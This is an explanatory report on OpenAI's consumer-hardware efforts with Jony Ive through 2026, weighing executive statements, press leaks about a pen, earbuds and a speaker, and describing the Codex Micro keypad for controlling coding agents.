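# OpenAI's first consumer device: what was shown, sold and reported in 2026

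## OpenAI's hardware project before 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began working with the former Apple designer Jony Ive in 2023, and they have been developing consumer hardware together. By early December 2026, OpenAI had put one device on sale, a small keyboard for controlling Codex, its AI agent for writing software. As far as news coverage up to 23 November shows, it had not unveiled the screenless smart speaker that journalists expect to be its first product with Ive.

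"OpenAI's device" has referred to several objects. In May 2025, people used the phrase for a pocket-sized gadget that would sit beside a laptop and a phone. In 2026, it could mean the speaker, the keyboard or a phone, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly ruled out a year earlier. Much of the confusion dates from 2025, when Altman and Ive often talked about the device without showing the public anything.

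### Jony Ive, LoveFrom and io

Ive spent more than two decades at Apple, where he worked on the iMac, the iPhone and the iPad and rose to chief design officer. He left in 2019 and started a design firm, LoveFrom, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI recruits legendary iPhone designer Jony Ive to work on AI hardware*.

His interest in AI hardware became public in September 2023. Confino (2023), in *Blockbuster report of OpenAI's talks with iPhone designer Jony Ive*, covered a news story that OpenAI and Ive were discussing a device. On 21 May 2025, Altman and Ive (2025) gave their own account in *A letter from Sam & Jony*. They wrote that LoveFrom had "quietly" begun collaborating with OpenAI two years before, which fits the 2023 story. Their early ideas turned into designs, and at some point they decided that the work needed its own company.

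Ive founded that company, io, in 2024 with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Hankey had succeeded Ive as head of industrial design at Apple. Tan had run product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch, and he went on to lead hardware at OpenAI. io also brought in engineers, physicists and manufacturing specialists, many of whom, according to the letter, had worked together for decades.

OpenAI bought io for almost $6.5 billion, all in stock. The deal did not include LoveFrom. Fortune (2025) reported that it was OpenAI's largest acquisition at the time and that about 55 io engineers and designers would join a staff of roughly 5,000. The price comes to nearly $120 million for each person who joined. Since io had no product on the market, OpenAI was paying for the team and whatever it had in development.

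Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. His firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent but took over design for all of OpenAI, including software. Dezeen, a design magazine, repeated the New York Times's more cautious wording that Ive and his firm would keep "a degree of independence". When Ive later spoke about dates, he did so as the leader of the design work, who presumably knows how far along it is, but OpenAI's management decides when to announce and sell a product.

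The deal closed on 9 July 2025. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, noticed that OpenAI had put its page about io back online that day without the short film that had introduced the partnership. He presumed the film was missing because of a trademark dispute with a rival start-up, iyO. OpenAI had also begun writing "io Products, Inc." instead of "io".

Altman and Ive's letter gave no price, release date or product description. Its one hint, as news outlets quoted it in May 2025, was an ambition to "develop, engineer and manufacture a new family of products". The version on OpenAI's site lacks those words, and the sentence there reads "our ambitions demanded an entirely new company".

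### What Altman and Ive promised in 2025

The first public date came in the film, where the pair spoke of sharing their work "next year", meaning 2026. Sharing could mean a demonstration, a photograph or a product on sale. Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reports that OpenAI said after the acquisition that it would show its first products in 2026.

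Altman gave his staff much more detail. The Wall Street Journal reviewed a recording of an internal meeting from the same week, and other outlets summarized its report. According to Quartz's summary, Altman said that the collaboration would produce a "family of devices" and that the goal was to ship the first by the end of 2026. He told employees that they were not making a phone or smart glasses.

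MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025) gives the fullest description of the device, which would fit in a pocket, have no screen, and be aware of its owner's surroundings and life. Altman and Ive pitched it as a "third core device" to keep in a pocket or on a desk alongside a MacBook Pro and an iPhone. Both wanted to wean people off screens.

Altman also told staff that OpenAI would ship 100 million devices, though he set no date for reaching that number. "We're not going to ship 100 million devices literally on day one," he said, as quoted by AppleInsider. He said OpenAI would get there "faster than any company has ever shipped 100 million of something new before". According to Cult of Mac's account of the same recording, he thought the partnership could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. He was explaining a very expensive purchase to his employees,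 and the figures are better evidence of his ambition than of a production schedule.

The device's physical form was in doubt from the first week. Ive was reportedly sceptical of wearable devices, yet the day after the announcement Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows electronics suppliers, gave details of what Cult of Mac described as a wearable. Both accounts are compatible with a "family" of products, but the phrase is broad enough to fit almost any rumour.

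Later in 2025, journalists reported that Luxshare, a Chinese manufacturer, would build the device and that OpenAI had approached another supplier, Goertek, about speaker modules. The reported release window, late 2026 or early 2027, extended past the goal Altman had set in May.

Altman and Ive appeared in October at DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference. They discussed the work on stage but did not present a device or name a launch date.

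Altman and Ive came closer to giving a date in November 2025, when Laurene Powell Jobs interviewed them at an event held by her organisation, Emerson Collective. Altman said the prototypes were ready and promised a device that would bring its users peace and calm. One of the two men said it would arrive in less than two years. Ive is usually credited with that estimate, but Fortune's account of the interview (2025) attributes it to Altman. The estimate set an outer limit of November 2027. It was consistent with the May goal, since a device that shipped in December 2026 would also arrive in less than two years. But a company confident of shipping within thirteen months would have had little reason to give so loose an estimate in public.

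### Unveiling and shipping

In this report, a company unveils a product when it presents it publicly, or at least publishes an image of it, even if nobody can buy it yet. A leaked photograph does not count. A company ships a product when it delivers it to paying customers. A teaser is only a public hint that a product is coming.

*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to unveil its speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027, with the warning that the timeline could change. On that schedule, OpenAI would keep the promise in the film but miss the goal Altman gave his staff.

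Headlines often blur the difference between unveiling a device and selling it, because "debut", "launch" and "arrive" can mean either. For example, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was on track to unveil a device in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026), published the same day, noted that he had not committed to the device going on sale that year. Four days later, Axios wrote that OpenAI had scheduled it "to be released" in the same period, suggesting that people would be able to buy it by the end of the year.

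The phrase "Set for 2026 Release" in the May 2025 MacRumors headline also made an internal goal, stated in a private meeting, sound almost like an announcement.

OpenAI's keyboard was on the market by the summer of 2026. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) treats the keyboard as OpenAI's first shipping hardware and the speaker as the first device from the io team. That distinction seems right, because nobody who listened to Altman in May 2025 would have expected a keyboard for programmers. One could still argue that the keyboard counts as the company's first device and that it shipped well ahead of time.

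### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Of all the hardware that people have linked to OpenAI, only the keyboard is on sale. A product on sale is the best evidence because anyone can buy it, take it apart and check the price without trusting OpenAI or a reporter.

On-the-record statements by named OpenAI executives come next. They are good evidence of what the company intends at the time, and the speaker can be held to them, but they are weaker evidence of what will happen. Lehane described his timeline as the "most likely" one, and hardware schedules slip for reasons that a spokesman doesn't control.

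Court filings rank a little lower because most of a filing is argument, which lawyers select and phrase to win. This holds even though lying to a court, unlike exaggerating at a conference, carries penalties. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over trade secrets (confidential business information that the law protects against theft). OpenAI told the court that it "is developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. This confirms only that the project exists. Each company has also accused the other's people of taking confidential files, but these remain accusations until a judge or jury rules on them. Sworn declarations are the exception, because a fact that an executive states under oath about his own product is better evidence than anything he says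 in an interview.

Press reports rely on unnamed sources or on material that the public cannot see. Nearly everything known about the speaker comes from these reports, including Bloomberg's description of a doughnut-shaped device that will cost more than $300. Their record on this project is respectable, and the 2023 story about talks with Ive turned out to be true. The Wall Street Journal had a recording of Altman's talk to staff, so he almost certainly spoke of shipping by the end of 2026, although he said this privately and did not promise it to the public. An unnamed employee's memory of a prototype is weaker evidence, and even an accurate report of a plan becomes outdated when the plan changes.

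Retelling also introduces errors. According to AppleInsider and Cult of Mac, Ive told OpenAI's staff about "a new design movement", but Quartz, citing the same Journal story, quoted him as saying "new design moment". The difference is unimportant here, but a similar error in a date or price would matter much more.

Supplier rumours deserve the least trust, because a parts maker may know that a customer has asked for a quotation or placed an order without knowing what the finished product is or whether the customer will ever sell it. Such claims can still spread, as the phone reports of November 2026 did. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times, citing supply-chain sources, reported that a subsidiary of the manufacturer Foxconn had won an order to assemble an OpenAI smartphone. A user on X posted about it, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from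 iPhone manufacturer*, covered the story on 19 November. Four days later Shaik (2026), in *OpenAI's smartphone could challenge Samsung Galaxy phones*, discussed how the phone might affect Samsung. Both articles concern the same reported Foxconn order, so they do not count as separate confirmations of it. The wearable Kuo described in May 2025 was also a supplier rumour, and eighteen months later OpenAI had still not shown such a device.

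## What was promised and reported in January 2026

Chris Lehane spoke about the device on 19 January 2026, in an on-stage interview with the reporter Ina Fried at Axios House, the news outlet's venue in Davos during the World Economic Forum. A week earlier, an anonymous leaker had described a pair of OpenAI earbuds in detail, including the chip and the sales target. By 21 January, a post was circulating that credited Lehane with the leaker's claims, although Axios's account of the interview contains none of them.

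### Lehane's words

Axios published his remarks in fragments. He listed "devices" among OpenAI's big attractions for 2026 and said he would have news to share "much later in the year". He said OpenAI was "looking at something in the latter part [of 2026]", which he called the "most likely" timeline, but added that "we will see how things advance". Axios opened its article by saying that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year, and other outlets repeated that claim.

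Only "on track" is a quotation in that sentence; "unveil" is Axios's own word. In a recap of the event two days later, *"You have to take control of your destiny" in today's AI world* (2026), Axios wrote instead that OpenAI is "on track" to release the device this year.

"Unveil" is still the better-supported version, because Axios's first article adds that Lehane did not commit to the device going on sale in 2026. A reporter who had just heard him promise a release would be unlikely to write that.

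It is harder to tell what Lehane meant by "something in the latter part". Axios put those words directly after the remark about sales and joined the two with "but". Perhaps Fried had asked when people could buy the device, and Lehane thought late 2026 was likely but did not promise it. He may equally have been talking only about the unveiling. Quartz took him to mean sales and wrote that 2026 was the "most likely" release date. Hall, in *OpenAI teases hardware unveil this year*, took the narrower view that OpenAI might not ship anything in 2026 but would at least show something, which agreed with industry reports of a 2027 launch.

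It is fairer to hold Lehane to the narrower reading, that OpenAI expected to present a device publicly in the second half of 2026, and he hedged even that. "Much later in the year" points to the autumn or winter.

He gave no sale date, price or name, and he declined to say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else. eWeek's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Timeline for Its First-Ever Hardware Reveal* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released an image or a confirmed list of features either. The closest thing to an official description was still the November 2025 conversation, in which Ive said he loved products that people use "almost without thought" and Altman said he had felt no urge to "take a bite out of" an early prototype.

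Lehane's statement is also weaker evidence because he is OpenAI's policy chief and does not run its hardware team. He was presumably relaying a schedule that others had set. Axios's recap gives more space to his comments on child safety and advertising in ChatGPT than to the device.

### How "unveil" became "release"

Axios itself began to change the wording. Its first article used "debut" in the headline, and the next morning Axios (2026) led its newsletter with "OpenAI to debut first device in late 2026", though the text below still used "unveil" and included Lehane's caveats. The recap that used "release" followed on 21 January. Axios's explainer of 23 January, which also used "released", kept the "most likely" caveat but left out the point about sales. There is no sign that Lehane had said anything new in the meantime.

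Other outlets mostly worked from Axios's text. Many published their stories on 20 and 21 January, before Axios (2026) shared a video of the interview in its 22 January newsletter. MacRumors' *OpenAI on Track to Unveil First AI Device This Year* (2026) kept the verb "unveil" and, like Axios, reported no commitment to sales. Firstpost's *OpenAI exec confirms its first AI device to debut in 2026* (2026) changed "on track" to "scheduled", a firmer word than any Axios quoted from Lehane. 9to5Google's *OpenAI is planning to launch hardware 'later in the year'* dropped "much" from the quotation in its headline.

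HotHardware's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* made the strongest claim about sales, describing OpenAI as "poised to bring its hardware to market" towards the second half of the year. A reader would expect to be able to buy the device by December.

Android Authority's *Here's when OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device could be unveiled* (2026) was right about the unveiling but added that OpenAI "might also start selling it in 2026". Lehane had neither suggested this nor ruled it out. The article also took the plural "devices" as a hint that several products were coming. This seems like weak evidence, since people often say "devices" when they mean hardware in general.

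These changes are small compared with those made when writers combined the interview with the earbud leak. The headline of Saleem's *OpenAI Says Its First Consumer AI Device* began with "OpenAI Says" and included the earbuds and a sales target of up to 50 million units, although the article credited the sales figure to Taiwan's Economic Daily News. In a social-media post circulating on 21 January, Nystedt (2026) wrote that OpenAI would unveil earbuds called Sweetpea in September and that shipments would reach 40 to 50 million in 2027, according to media reports citing Lehane. Axios's account does not mention earbuds, September or a sales target. Anyone who saw only the post would have believed that a named OpenAI executive had confirmed the whole leak.

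Some reports kept the original wording. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that Lehane had said OpenAI was set to "unveil" the product in the second half of the year, and noted that the device still had no release date.

### The pocket-sized assistant

The oldest description of the device circulating in January 2026 was of a palm-sized assistant without a screen, much like the one Altman had described to his staff in May 2025. Quartz repeated it in its story about Lehane, along with 2025 reports that technical problems might delay the launch. The similarity to Altman's account makes this description more credible than most rumours about the project, but his account was eight months old by then, and the design could have changed.

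At the start of the month, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the device would be "largely audio-based", citing three people with knowledge of it (quoted in Christoffel, *OpenAI device will be 'audio-based' with new ChatGPT models, per report*). OpenAI was also preparing a new audio model for the device, according to one person, and hoped to release the model in the first quarter of 2026. The model would handle interruptions better and could talk while the user was talking, which OpenAI's existing models could not do. These improvements matter more on a device with no screen than in an app, because the user cannot fall back on typing.

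The Information expected the device to launch around the beginning of 2027. It also mentioned glasses and a smart speaker without a display, but only as ideas that OpenAI had discussed.

This was the best-sourced report of the month, because three people agreed on a fairly modest claim that did not depend on a parts supplier guessing what its customer was building. The claim was also vague, since "largely audio-based" could describe a pen, a pair of earbuds or a speaker.

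### Gumdrop, the reported pen

Reports that the device would be a pen came mainly from the Asian business press. The Economic Daily News, citing supply-chain sources, described a device still in the design phase that might be either a smart pen or a portable audio gadget. The Decoder's *Project Gumdrop* summarises reports that the device would have a microphone and a camera and would let its owner send handwritten notes straight to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was aiming for a launch in 2026 or 2027. According to TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China's Luxshare to Foxconn*, the South Korean newspaper Chosun Daily, citing industry sources, described the device more definitely as a pen that combined handwriting, voice and ChatGPT.

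Later accounts added that the pen was about the size of an iPod Shuffle and had no screen. Saleem wrote that the device was not a wearable, but also that its owner might hang it around the neck.

Sources disagree about what the code name "Gumdrop" referred to. Many articles used it for the pen, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Working on Three Hardware Devices* cites a blogger known as Smart Pikachu, who used it for the whole hardware effort and counted three projects in "vendor evaluation", the stage at which a company compares possible suppliers. If the blogger was right, a report that "Gumdrop" had changed manufacturers is weak evidence that OpenAI was making a pen.

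The reports of a pen came from suppliers or people close to them, and according to the most detailed account, the design was unfinished. The reports are decent evidence that OpenAI was asking manufacturers about a small portable device with a camera and a microphone, but weak evidence that the device would be a pen, and even weaker evidence that a pen would be OpenAI's first device.

### Sweetpea, the reported earbuds

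The Sweetpea rumour also began with Smart Pikachu, a blogger who posts on X and the Chinese network Weibo. On 12 January the blogger posted "fresh detail" on a "To-go" hardware project covered in an earlier post, saying it was "now confirmed" as an audio product to replace Apple's AirPods, with the internal code name Sweetpea. Because this post revised an earlier account, some of the pen rumours and the earbud rumours may have been about the same project.

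The details were unusually specific. Android Authority's *OpenAI could launch earbuds with an 'unseen before' design later this year* (2026) lists most of them:

- a metal main unit shaped like an "eggstone", holding two pill-shaped pieces that rest behind the ears
- a smartphone-class chip made with a 2-nanometre process, with Samsung's Exynos the favourite
- a second, custom chip that would "replace iPhone actions by commanding Siri"
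- a release in September 2026 and 40 to 50 million units in the first year

The leaker also posted a diagram of the parts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods* identifies a window for sensing electrical signals from muscles, a ceramic window that touches the skin, and an ultrasonic transmitter and receiver. None of these is needed to play music. If the diagram was genuine, the designers wanted the device to pick up the wearer's small movements as well as speech.

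The schedule is the least believable part. In early January, the Economic Daily News reported that OpenAI's first device was in the design phase, and The Information reported that it was about a year from launch. For Sweetpea to go on sale in September, either both reports were wrong or OpenAI had a second product, much further along, that neither publication had reported. The sales target is also hard to believe. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, said at Axios House that the industry was shipping about 10 million AI-equipped glasses a year. OpenAI, which had never sold a consumer device, would have had to sell four or five times that number in its first year.

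Several newspapers repeated parts of the leak, which made it look better supported than it was. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue to What Its Secret Consumer Hardware* credits the September date and the 40 to 50 million units to the Economic Daily News. Taiwan's Commercial Times, which TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026* summarises, reported the 2-nanometre chip and the possible Exynos, and added that the earbuds would do some processing themselves and use cloud-based models for the rest. These figures match the leaker's exactly. The newspapers may have heard them from the same supplier or simply read the post, so their reports don't independently confirm the leak.

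The leak also conflicted with evidence from OpenAI's side. MacRumors noted that court filings in 2025 had suggested the first device would not be a wearable, and said Sweetpea could be real but not the first product OpenAI would launch. Smart Pikachu, however, claimed that Ive's team had given the earbuds priority.

### The manufacturer, the chip and the price

The January reports mostly agreed on the manufacturer. In September 2025, The Information had reported that Luxshare would build the device. Neither company immediately responded when Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI taps Apple supplier to make AI device, the Information reports* (2025). Four months later, the Economic Daily News reported that OpenAI was moving the order to Foxconn, the Taiwanese group that assembles iPhones, because it did not want the device made in China, and that production would take place in Vietnam or the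 United States. Jing and Hsiao reported the same move in *OpenAI's Gumdrop device aims to break free from Apple, Google grip* for the trade publication DIGITIMES, also from supply-chain sources. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked about it.

Smart Pikachu said that Foxconn had instructions to prepare for five devices by the end of 2028, possibly including a pen and a "home-style" device.

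In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would work with Foxconn on hardware for AI data centres, with no commitment to buy anything. The agreement did not cover a consumer device. It makes a device order more plausible, since the companies were already talking, but does not confirm one. Foxconn's suppliers and investors also had reasons to want the rumour to be true. According to The Decoder, Foxconn had lost all its AirPods work to Luxshare and reportedly saw OpenAI's devices as a way to recover.

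The chip was much less certain. The Exynos claim came from the leak and the Commercial Times, while Amon said that Qualcomm had "been working with" OpenAI. He would not say whether the device would use a Qualcomm chip and left that for OpenAI to discuss. His remark does not rule out a Samsung chip, because OpenAI could use different suppliers for different products, but it is the only one of these claims from a named executive.

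No January report gave a retail price. The nearest thing was Smart Pikachu's claim that Sweetpea's bill of materials (BOM), the total cost of its parts, was "closer to a phone BOM". SoundGuys' *The race for AI earbuds just got real* (2026) quotes the claim and concludes that the earbuds would not be cheap. The first dollar figure came in February, when The Information put the speaker at $200 to $300, as 9to5Mac reported.

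### The January claims

| | Lehane, 19 January | Reports and leaks in January |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "On track" to unveil in the second half of 2026; no commitment on sales | About a year away (The Information); 2026 or 2027 (Economic Daily News, on Gumdrop); September 2026 (Smart Pikachu, on Sweetpea) |
| Form factor | Declined to say | Pocket-sized assistant, pen or behind-the-ear audio device; glasses and a speaker among the ideas discussed |
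| Screen | No details | None on the assistant, the pen or the speaker |
| Wearability | Declined to say | Sweetpea worn behind the ears; Gumdrop carried in a pocket or hung around the neck; 2025 court filings suggested a device that was not a wearable |
| Maker | No details | Foxconn in place of Luxshare, with production in Vietnam or the United States |
| Price | No details | No figure; Sweetpea's parts said to cost nearly as much as a phone's |

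## What OpenAI itself said and showed of the device in 2026

Under Lehane's timeline, OpenAI had until the end of December to present its device. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no picture of the io device from OpenAI, and no product name, launch invitation or demonstration. Most of the results dated from July to September, so the searches could have missed a small announcement later in the autumn, but they are much less likely to have missed a full unveiling of Ive's first OpenAI product. *‘The Show Must Go On’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the 1 December issue of an industry newsletter, included an item on OpenAI, but its gadget of the day was Meta's Muse Charm, which had just gone on sale.

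OpenAI has not publicly disclosed the device's form factor, price or release date. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have made only a few remarks about it, mostly in answer to interviewers.

### Altman on phones and voice

In a video on X in early May, Altman called the iPhone "the greatest piece of consumer hardware ever made" but argued that AI needed something new. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman calls iPhone ‘greatest hardware ever’* (2026), he thought the new hardware might have to follow a continuing conversation, remember earlier ones, learn its owner's preferences and stay aware of context.

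Most of that list is software, and an app on an ordinary phone can remember conversations and preferences. Only the last item gives much reason to build a new device, because a phone spends much of the day in a pocket with its camera covered. Altman had told his staff much the same a year earlier, so the video added little about the hardware.

On 9 July, the day after OpenAI introduced a new voice model, he gave an interview to CNBC's Julia Boorstin in Sun Valley, Idaho. "Voice is increasingly how I interact with A.I.," he said, according to CNBC's transcript (2026). He had always preferred typing, but he now found talking faster and thought differently when he talked. He had expected voice to appeal mainly to consumers until he saw how his staff used Codex. They might talk to it for half an hour to think through ideas, then leave it to do the work.

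Neither Altman nor Boorstin mentioned a device, but the interview is slightly relevant because a product without a screen depends on people wanting to talk to it. Altman said he preferred talking as long as he was not in a room with other people, which is an awkward exception for a speaker in a family home. The July model may be the audio model that The Information had expected in the first quarter, but Altman did not connect it with any device.

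### Brockman's "family of devices"

Brockman said more about the hardware in a late July video interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern. "We are building a family of devices," he told her. When Stern asked whether the device needed a screen, he answered "we'll just have to see", and on timing he said only "you should expect them soon", as quoted in T3's *OpenAI's first device could basically be a ChatGPT-powered Echo Show*.

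The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026) presented Brockman's remark as confirmation that OpenAI was making several devices. The remark was the clearest public statement by a senior executive about the range until then, but the phrase ‘family of devices’ dated from May 2025. Brockman did not say how many devices there were or which would come first. When Stern asked about the smart speaker described in press reports, Brockman neither confirmed nor denied it.

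Brockman also wouldn't name a form factor. *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the possibilities he left open, including a speaker with or without a screen, a pen and earphones. He said the devices should be very useful and that people should want them in their lives, which would apply to almost any successful product.

Writers drew different conclusions from the same conversation. The Next Web emphasised his claim that voice is "a far more natural way to interact with a machine" and took this as the premise of a device that people speak to instead of tapping. T3 thought he had stressed that the hardware would not be limited to voice, and guessed that one of the speakers might have a screen, like Amazon's Echo Show. T3's reading relies heavily on "we'll just have to see". An executive keeping a product secret would say that whether or not it had a screen, so it is poor evidence against the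 many reports of a screenless device.

According to T3, Brockman also said that having several devices would help OpenAI get value from the chips it is developing. The chip it had announced, Jalapeño, developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, is for data centres. OpenAI had not announced one for a personal device, and Brockman's remark leaves open whether the first product will contain an OpenAI chip.

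Stern also raised Apple's lawsuit. "We have no interest in other companies' trade secrets," Brockman replied, adding that OpenAI was "plenty innovative". He said the company had a long-term roadmap and was concentrating on its own technology, but he would not discuss the pending case further. The suit gave executives a reason, which Lehane had not had in January, to be careful about describing unreleased hardware.

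A few days later, on 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's AI newsletter, in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, that Brockman thinks people "contort" themselves around their machines and that clicking and typing are a "phase". This opinion about how people will use computers fits what he told Stern about voice, but OpenAI could act on it through an app as easily as through a new device.

### The missing "iPhone moment"

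Altman discussed the iPhone again on 24 August, in an interview with David Senra. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary whose title means "Altman's latest interview", reports that he did not think AI had yet had its iPhone moment. He thought all the technical parts existed, but people's way of interacting with the technology had not yet changed so much that nobody would want to go back.

He explained this by recalling handheld computers, such as the Palm, that he had tried around 2003 and 2004. Much of the technology later used in smartphones was already available, but these devices lacked one or two crucial kinds of interaction, such as multi-touch, and above all the product ideas behind the iPhone.

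Altman also admitted that he had used a computer in much the same way for 20 years. He still copied and pasted by hand and dealt with his email the old way, although he had an AI agent that should have changed this. He said this was because the products were not yet good enough to change his habits.

Altman had said in November 2025 that the prototypes were ready, but in these remarks, nine months later, he described the decisive product idea as something the industry still lacked. He may have been pitching Ive's device, and the two statements are compatible if he meant only that nobody had released such a product. But if he meant that nobody had thought of it, OpenAI was further from finishing than its other statements suggested. It is unclear from the translated summary which he meant.

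In the same interview, Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to overturn the software business immediately when it came out in 2023, but it did not. He concluded that economies have great inertia because people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools. Households with phones and laptops would have to overcome some of that inertia to adopt a device with no screen, so such a device may catch on slowly.

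### DevDay 2026

DevDay, on 29 September at Fort Mason in San Francisco, was the most obvious occasion for an unveiling because it fell in the second half of the year and Ive had appeared on stage at the previous one. When OpenAI announced the date, it called DevDay "our biggest event of the year" but did not mention hardware, and it ended the announcement with an invitation to start building with Codex.

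OpenAI launched more than 20 products and features at the event. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) picked out five, all of them software. If Altman had shown the io device, it would have been on that list. Scribner does not explicitly say that no hardware appeared, but he mentions hardware only in a closing note about what Altman had told a television channel.

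The main consumer launch was dots, software agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. A user gives a dot a task or a whole project, connects it to other apps and leaves it to work in the background. OpenAI says dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Altman called the agent "remarkably capable" and "always-on" in the keynote, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026).

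Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that people can phone their dots, and that OpenAI said texting would follow. A dot does its work on a remote machine, so its owner would need only a microphone and a loudspeaker to give it instructions and hear the results. Dots would therefore suit a screenless speaker rather well. But they also work with the phone that people already own, which makes it harder to explain why anyone should buy another device to reach them.

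Altman told an audience of 2,500 developers, "I have been waiting for this product for years," and said it was how he had always wanted to work with AI. Five weeks earlier he had complained to Senra that no product was good enough to change his habits. Dots seem to be at least part of his answer, and they require no new hardware.

The other launches were mostly for developers and businesses:

- GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI says comes close to its more powerful Astra model at coding and using a computer
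- Space, a shared workspace in ChatGPT for teams and their dots
- a service called the Decisions API, with which a company can hand narrow, repetitive choices to AI from a fixed set of outcomes
- a version of Codex that runs in the cloud, so that programmers can start or check on a job from a phone

Altman also introduced a $500 Pro subscription and a faster service tier called Ultrafast.

The lack of a device in this programme is only weak evidence of a delay. DevDay is for people who build on OpenAI's software, and a company might well prefer a separate event for a living-room product. Lehane had also promised news "much later in the year", so late September was early by his account.

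### "Worth waiting for"

Altman talked about hardware that day, though apparently not in the keynote. OpenAI had just decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, and before going on stage he told Kate Rooney on CNBC's *Halftime Report* that safety and security "have to stay way ahead of capabilities". He also called AI hardware "something that's worth waiting for". Scribner quotes the hardware remark at the end of an article about DevDay, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of the presentation.

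Scribner and Constantin both wrote, accurately, that he had "teased" hardware. Brockman's "you should expect them soon" was a stronger teaser because it loosely indicated when. The May video is a borderline case, since Altman described a need that everyone knew OpenAI was trying to meet. His remarks about voice in July and about the iPhone moment in August were opinions about technology, and people would have paid them much less attention if OpenAI had not been working with Ive.

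The three statements about timing became vaguer over the year. In January, Lehane named a half-year. In July, Brockman said "soon", which sounded closer but gave no deadline, and he did not say whether people should expect to see the devices or to buy them. T3 thought "soon" could mean an announcement in 2026, with shipping no earlier than February 2027, while Gangwar considered Brockman's statement similar to Lehane's timeline. By the end of September, Altman was asking people to be patient.

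Neither Brockman nor Altman repeated or withdrew the commitment to the second half of 2026 in these interviews, and Lehane's January estimate remained the only one of the three specific enough to be proved wrong. Brockman was arguably firmer than Lehane, since he added no similar caveat and, as president, presumably knows more about the product. Companies also tend to say less about dates as a launch approaches, to avoid spoiling it, and OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted less said after Apple sued. These reasons could explain the silence, but they would fit equally well whether the product was three months or a year away.

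## The Codex Micro keyboard, a device OpenAI did sell

OpenAI began taking orders for the Codex Micro eleven weeks before DevDay. It is a $230 macro pad, a small keyboard whose keys trigger preset commands instead of typing letters. Programmers keep it beside an ordinary keyboard and use it to control Codex.

The shop listing, OpenAI's *Codex Micro* (2026), gives it 13 mechanical switches, a dial, a joystick and a touch sensor. Beschizza (2026), in *A tiny keypad for chatting with chatbots*, counted 16 keys, which is right only if the last three controls count as keys. The main controls are:

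- six Agent Keys, each of which follows one Codex task and lights up to show its status
- command keys, including a Talk button and keys for accepting or rejecting what Codex proposes
- a dial that sets how much reasoning Codex does
- a joystick that starts a saved routine, such as debugging an error or reviewing a proposed change to the code

An Agent Key is white when its task is idle, blue when Codex is thinking and green when the task is complete, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's first branded hardware is... a light-up keyboard?* (2026). Amber means Codex needs a decision, and red means an error. OpenAI's listing lists "thinking" and "running" as separate states, so the lights should show whether an agent is reasoning or acting. However, neither Ars Technica nor Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Micro* (2026), a developer's guide to the device, lists a separate colour for "running".

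The keyboard connects by Bluetooth or USB-C to a Mac or Windows computer and works through the ChatGPT desktop app. It does none of the AI work itself. The Talk button uses the computer's microphone because the keyboard doesn't have one. Programmers who run Codex from a text terminal can reassign the keys to their own shortcuts, but Vaughan notes that they then lose the live status lights.

### Using it on a Codex task

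OpenAI's launch video shows someone using the keyboard to direct the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model as it makes a word game, according to a description that TaxHeal (2026) reposted. A programmer making a similar game might press the key for a new chat, then hold down the Talk button and describe the game aloud. The rules are simple, so she turns the dial to a low reasoning level. An Agent Key turns blue as Codex starts work. She then flicks the joystick up, which starts a code review by default, and gives a second agent some unrelated code to check.

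A few minutes later the first key turns amber because Codex needs permission to download a list of English words. She taps the key to bring up that task's window, reads the request and presses accept. When the key turns green, she tries the game, finds that it allows nonsense words, and holds the Talk button again to ask for a correction.

She could have done all of this with a mouse and an ordinary keyboard. The Micro's main advantage is that she can notice the amber light while looking at something else. The light shows only that Codex needs an answer, so she still has to read the request on the screen. Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026) raised the worry that a physical approval button makes it easy to grant an agent access by accident. With several agents waiting, she might also approve a request she had not read.

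### From merchandise to macro pad

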